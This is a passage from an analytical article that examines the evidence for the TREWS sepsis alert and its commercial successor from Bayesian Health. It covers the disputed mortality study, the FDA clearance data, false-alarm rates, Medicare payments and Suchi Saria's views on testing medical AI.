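| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

With these variables in the model, the difference in mortality shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points, or from 18.7 to 15.2 percent in relative terms. It was still statistically significant (p = 0.002). The differences in organ failure and length of stay also remained.

The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that the coin-flip bias explains the result. In the experiment, every patient in the prompt group had a lactate result, whereas the real groups differed by only nine percentage points on this measure. The gap in blood cultures was larger, about 19 points, but still too small to explain the result alone. To produce a 3.3-point difference in mortality, that gap would require patients without an early culture to die at a rate about 18 points higher than patients with one, a very wide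 difference in a group where roughly one patient in six died.

But the table also supports part of the critique. In seven out of ten promptly confirmed cases, staff had ordered a blood culture before the alert appeared, so TREWS was often flagging patients in whom they already suspected an infection. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can measure a clinician's suspicion directly. Orders are a crude substitute for what a doctor notices at the bedside, as admission counts are for staffing. The group's own study of how doctors used the system had found that they were more likely to dismiss alerts on sepsis patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. Those patients fell into the comparison group, and statistical adjustment can remove only recorded differences.

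More data of the same kind would not fix the comparison. Even if the remaining 2.7 points are entirely real and prompt recognition of sepsis does save lives, the study does not show how many of those prompt recognitions would have happened without TREWS. A doctor who treated sepsis quickly but ignored the icon was also counted as not having confirmed it promptly. The system plausibly helped some patients, but the evidence does not support a claim that it cut deaths by 18 percent.

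The sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, shows how much a warning system can depend on doctors' suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87 percent of the time. This fell to 63 percent with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. The figures are probably AUCs, in which case the last is barely better than guessing. In practice the model missed two-thirds of cases, and staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of its alerts in 2023. TREWS did far better: it flagged 82 percent of cases, and staff evaluated 89 percent of its alerts. But the hospitals and definitions differed, and the 82 percent includes patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

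### What a randomized trial would add

A trial could settle the matter by running TREWS in every hospital but showing its alerts only in some, chosen at random. Researchers would then compare all flagged patients in the two groups of hospitals, whether or not doctors acted on the alerts. With enough hospitals, differences in doctors' speed, crowding and the difficulty of cases would tend to even out between the groups, but five hospitals would be too few. Randomizing by doctor within each hospital would give larger numbers, but a patient often sees several doctors, so some patients in the comparison group would benefit from alerts shown to other doctors.

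The SCREEN trial, published in *JAMA* in 2025, tested a much simpler alert in this way at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It ran silently on every ward at first, and then the wards, in random order, began showing it to staff. The analysis covered 60,055 admissions.

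Death rates were almost identical, at 3.2 percent with visible alerts and 3.1 percent with silent ones, according to Critical Care Reviews. But the visible alerts came later, during the pandemic, when more patients had COVID-19 or weakened immune systems. After adjusting for the period and the ward, the researchers estimated a relative reduction in deaths of 15 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 23). Visible alerts were also associated with more cardiac arrest calls, more new dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads after antibiotic use. Randomization removed the problem of doctors choosing which alerts to confirm, but the staggered start made the result depend on how well the statistical model accounted for time. A trial of TREWS would do better to run both arms over the same months.

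It appears that by late 2026 no one had published a randomized trial of TREWS, and no outside team had published an estimate of the system's effect on deaths. In October 2026, Mirugwe still cited the 2022 mortality study as the evidence that TREWS works, and called it a trial. The medical reference service epocrates has linked an 18 percent reduction in sepsis mortality to use in "dozens of U.S. hospitals", although the figure closely matches the 2022 result from five hospitals.

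## Bayesian Health, federal clearance and her case for stricter testing of medical AI

Saria founded Bayesian Health in 2018, the year the main studies of TREWS began collecting data at Johns Hopkins. In 2021 the company announced a $15 million investment led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its best-known customer outside Johns Hopkins is Cleveland Clinic, which tried the software at one hospital before extending it to others. The product comes directly from TREWS. In its application for extra Medicare payments, the company described its Sepsis Flagging Device as "previously named" TREWS, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Tracking Form for Applicants for New Technology Add-on Payments*.

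In the 2022 mortality study, the researchers disclosed that a license agreement with Bayesian Health entitled Saria, Henry and Johns Hopkins to a share of revenue. Saria and the university also owned equity in the company, and the university had approved the arrangement under its conflict-of-interest policies. Two of the study's main critics had founded a competing company, so people with a financial stake wrote much of the published argument over TREWS. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no such stake when it reviewed the device, but it used data that Bayesian Health supplied.

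### Clearance by comparison

The FDA cleared the device through its 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that it improves patient outcomes. The company names the older device and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions and that the new device performs comparably.

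Bayesian Health chose Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The summary that the FDA (2026) released with its clearance letter compares the two.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Sepsis Flagging Device |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Any adult in emergency or acute hospital care |
| Main inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Timing | One prediction | New prediction within an hour of new data |
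| Output | Risk score and one of four risk categories | "Sepsis Risk High" flag |

The ImmunoScore helps with patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, since that suspicion is why they order a blood culture. Bayesian Health's device also monitors patients whom nobody suspects of having an infection. This is harder but potentially more useful, because a warning helps most when staff would otherwise have missed the illness. It also exposes many more healthy patients to false alarms. The FDA accepted that both products serve the same purpose, helping clinicians judge the risk of sepsis within 24 hours.

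The device's 115 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, past illnesses and the complaint that brought the patient to the emergency department. They also include procedures, medications and requests for specialist consultations, which partly reflect how doctors at a particular hospital practice. Saria had warned in her research on dataset shift that such inputs can lead to wrong predictions when a model is moved to a hospital where doctors practice differently. TREWS left out antibiotics, but the FDA summary does not list the medications the commercial device uses.

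The company tested how the device performs on flawed data by slightly altering measurements and simulating different rates of missing inputs. Those tests are relevant to a faulty sensor or a late laboratory result. They would not show how the device performs when a test order is recorded correctly but means something different, as in a hospital that orders the same test for nearly everyone.

### The validation study

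Bayesian Health tested the device on 7,732 encounters, each a single emergency visit or hospital admission, involving 7,298 adults at four hospitals across three sites. A computer first ruled out encounters with no sign of infection and related organ damage, using criteria that infectious disease physicians had specified. Physicians reviewed the records of the rest to decide who had developed sepsis and when. They also checked a sample of the encounters the computer had ruled out. This process identified 233 encounters with sepsis, about 3 percent of the total.

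The device flagged 185 of the 233 sepsis encounters within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4 percent. It did not flag 6,715 of the other 7,499 encounters, a specificity of 89.5 percent. No definitive test for sepsis exists, so the device was compared with physicians' judgments. The FDA therefore calls these measures positive and negative percent agreement.

A flag counted as a success if it appeared within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The summary does not break down the 185 successes into those before and after onset, so the 79.4 percent figure does not show how often the device gave an early warning. It also does not show how often staff had already begun treatment.

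The study's preset target required the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to exceed 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met this target, with an interval of 88.8 to 90.2 percent, but sensitivity did not, with an interval of 74.2 to 84.6 percent. By a standard approximation, the device would have needed to catch about 198 of the 233 cases to pass, 13 more than it did.

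The FDA cleared the device anyway, citing "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags. It reasoned that Bayesian Health had tested its product on every patient who came in, whereas the ImmunoScore is for patients already suspected of having sepsis, among whom the condition is more common. That difference is a fair reason to expect more false alarms, but it is a weaker explanation for the missed target, which concerned patients the device failed to flag in time. The summary also gives no performance figures for the ImmunoScore, so readers cannot use it to compare how well the two products perform.

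The agency found no statistically significant differences in performance by race, gender, age or ethnicity. This is limited reassurance because there were only 233 cases, and a group with 40 of them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The summary does not give separate results for the four hospitals, which would have helped reveal dataset shift, since a model can perform well on average and still work badly at one hospital.

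### Why most flags were wrong

The device produced 1,895 flags during the study, and only 221 of them, or 11.7 percent, were correct, mostly because sepsis was rare. Among 1,000 encounters like those in the study, about 30 involve sepsis, and the device flags 24 of them in time. It also flags 10.5 percent of the other 970, or about 101. So about 24 of the 125 flagged encounters, or 19 percent, are flagged correctly.

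The fall from 19 to 11.7 percent comes from counting flags instead of encounters. The device makes a new prediction as data arrive, so it can flag the same patient repeatedly. The 185 encounters it caught had 221 timely flags, about 1.2 each. The other 1,674 flags counted as false. Most presumably fell on the 784 flagged encounters without sepsis, at up to two per encounter, but the total also includes flags on septic patients outside the 24-hour window, some of which may have been useful to a doctor.

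The same software would look much better in a group of patients where sepsis was more common. If 20 percent had sepsis, as might happen where doctors already suspected it, about 65 percent of flagged encounters would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The low figure is mainly a result of monitoring every patient. But staff still have to deal with the false flags, and in these four hospitals they would have seen between eight and nine flags for every correct one.

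Bayesian Health has used a more flattering number, saying that physicians confirmed one in three cases. This probably comes from the TREWS study, in which clinicians confirmed sepsis in about 34 percent of all alerts, including those they never evaluated. That figure and the 11.7 percent from the FDA study measure different things. The TREWS figure reflects the opinions of clinicians who had just seen the alert. In the FDA study, physicians judged the records afterward, and each flag counted separately, with a penalty for bad timing.

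A comparison by encounter is closer to like for like.

| | TREWS, 2018–20 | Sepsis Flagging Device, FDA study |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 469,419 | 7,732 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 2% | 3% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 79% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 25% | About 19% |

By these figures, the commercial device flagged 10.5 percent of patients without sepsis, about twice the share that TREWS had flagged (about 5 percent). The software may not have become worse, because the studies defined sepsis differently and the FDA study had a stricter rule on timing. One plausible reason for the difference is that the first version of TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction, which made its alerts later but more selective. Whatever the reason, hospitals that buy the device should not assume they will get the false alarm rate published in 2022.

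Bayesian Health's claims about deaths also go further than the research. The company has presented the 18 percent figure as a reduction in mortality that its software achieved. The 2022 study found lower mortality among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly, and concluded that such systems have the potential to improve outcomes. The FDA cleared the device as an aid to detecting sepsis and predicting its risk. The validation study in the agency's review compared flags with diagnoses and did not measure deaths.

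### The Medicare payment

Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, depending on the diagnosis and its severity. The hospital must cover the cost of new software from that amount. The New Technology Add-on Payment temporarily covers part of that cost for products that Medicare considers new and costly enough. Since October 1, 2026, hospitals have been able to claim up to $61.84 for each case in which they use the Sepsis Flagging Device, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a guide from an association of hospital finance managers.

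The standard formula is

Add-on = the smaller of 65% × (cost of the technology) and 65% × (cost of the stay − standard payment)

with no add-on when the stay costs less than the standard payment. *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026) gives the same 65 percent basis for another AI product, which reads CT scans. A maximum of $61.84 therefore implies that the sepsis software costs about $95 per case. If a stay costs the hospital $40 more than Medicare's standard payment, the hospital receives $26. It receives the full $61.84 only if the excess is at least $95.

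To set the payment, Medicare had to convert a subscription into a cost per patient, which depends on how many patients a hospital is assumed to monitor. The resulting maximum payment was the lowest of the 16 that Medicare approved through the same route that year. For an aortic stent in the same group, a hospital can receive up to $35,880.

The FDA had designated Bayesian Health's device a Breakthrough Device, a status intended to speed up promising products for serious conditions. This made it eligible for Medicare's alternative pathway, on which an applicant must show that its product is new and meets the cost test, but not that it is a substantial clinical improvement. Most commenters supported the proposed payment, HFMA reports, but some raised concerns about the device's performance and others argued that hospitals should treat it as an ordinary operating cost. Medicare replied that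 the pathway exempted the company from proving clinical improvement, and approved the payment unchanged.

Products needed FDA authorization by May 1, 2026, and the clearance came on April 30. Medicare turned down a heart-imaging product called the CARA System because it missed the deadline. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that Medicare is abolishing the alternative pathway for applications from fiscal year 2028 onward. A delay would therefore have cost Bayesian Health more than a year's payments, and the company would have had to show that its device substantially improves diagnosis or treatment compared with existing technology.

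Medicare ended the pathway because it had doubts about paying extra on such limited evidence. It wants every product that receives an add-on to demonstrate a benefit to patients. The change applies to new applications, so Bayesian Health keeps its approval. Under the current rules on how long a technology counts as new, the payments could continue through September 2029. Bayesian Health (2026) announced the approval on September 2, describing the product as an "FDA-cleared continuous AI sepsis monitor". The approval is a decision about payment, not a finding that the device saves lives.

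### What she wants from medical AI

Saria has argued for years that medicine uses AI too little and doesn't test it rigorously enough. She told Timmerman Report that banks "can't imagine" detecting fraud without AI because it has made them faster and more accurate. Health care spent the past decade moving from paper to digital records, she said, yet people there still speak of AI as something for the future. The comparison is limited because a bank can usually find out from the customer whether a suspicious charge was fraudulent, while a hospital often cannot tell whether a flagged patient needed the treatment, a difficulty her group also faced with TREWScore.

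Saria set out her standard for testing in an August 2026 interview, *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, on the medical journal podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds. In her view, good performance on past records is only a starting point. Developers must then test the model prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive, fit it into the way clinicians work, persuade doctors to use it and keep monitoring it. The model must also pay for itself, or hospitals will drop it.

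In the interview, she complained that many health AI tools prepare for visits, transcribe conversations or support billing, while few directly help clinicians care for patients. She would like software to become a third kind of treatment, alongside drugs and devices, and to identify when to act, what to do and for which patient. An investor might answer that transcription is popular because it saves doctors time and its mistakes are easy to correct. A sepsis alert is useful only if it changes a medical decision, so it needs much better evidence than transcription does.

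Saria has suggested that good regulation could speed adoption by giving people confidence. She made the point in a conversation with Vijay Pande of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in her company, where she described her products as "clinical copilots" that support care teams. According to the firm's account on a16z, she also stressed continuous monitoring and oversight as a way to build trust. This position suits a company that has obtained FDA clearance, since stricter rules would burden competitors that have not. It is also consistent with her research on models failing in new hospitals, which she did before her company had a cleared product to protect.

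She has also worked on standards through the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, universities and technology companies that writes guidance on testing and monitoring medical AI. Johns Hopkins was an early member, and Saria contributed to the coalition's early work. She appeared with John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic, one of the coalition's leaders, in Chilcast's *Building Responsible AI for Healthcare*. The panel favored rules that protect patients without stifling new products, and wanted people from varied backgrounds to help write them. Some coalition members have a conflict of interest because they sell the products its guidance would cover. Building these systems is part of why Saria knows their technical problems well, but it also gives her a financial interest in which tests become standard.

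### Her standard applied to her own product

Her product meets some of these requirements better than most. Her group tested the adoption and daily use of TREWS on real wards. She sees getting doctors to respond as a large part of the problem, and Pushkin's *Using AI to Help Doctors Save Lives* (2024), another podcast interview, gave it as much weight as detecting the illness. The add-on payment helps with the cost, though only for a few years.

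There is less evidence on whether patients benefit. The FDA summary does not cover whether a flag led to faster treatment, and the company still relies on the disputed 2022 mortality study for evidence on survival.

Her idea of software as a third kind of treatment makes the gap more noticeable. The maker of a new drug must usually show in controlled trials that the drug works before the FDA approves it. The maker of a 510(k) device usually needs only to show that it is comparable to an existing one. Bayesian Health took the device route, which was legal and normal for this type of software. But an alert meant to tell doctors when to act and what to do has a purpose similar to a drug's, so it would be reasonable to ask for a randomized trial.

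Bayesian Health's monitoring plan closely follows Saria's principles. The company is to track accuracy by encounter and by flag for as long as the device is on the market, investigate any decline by looking for differences between the validation data and actual use, and correct problems where necessary. It must also report the device's performance to the hospitals and staff who use it, but outside researchers can check the results only if the company or its customers publish them.
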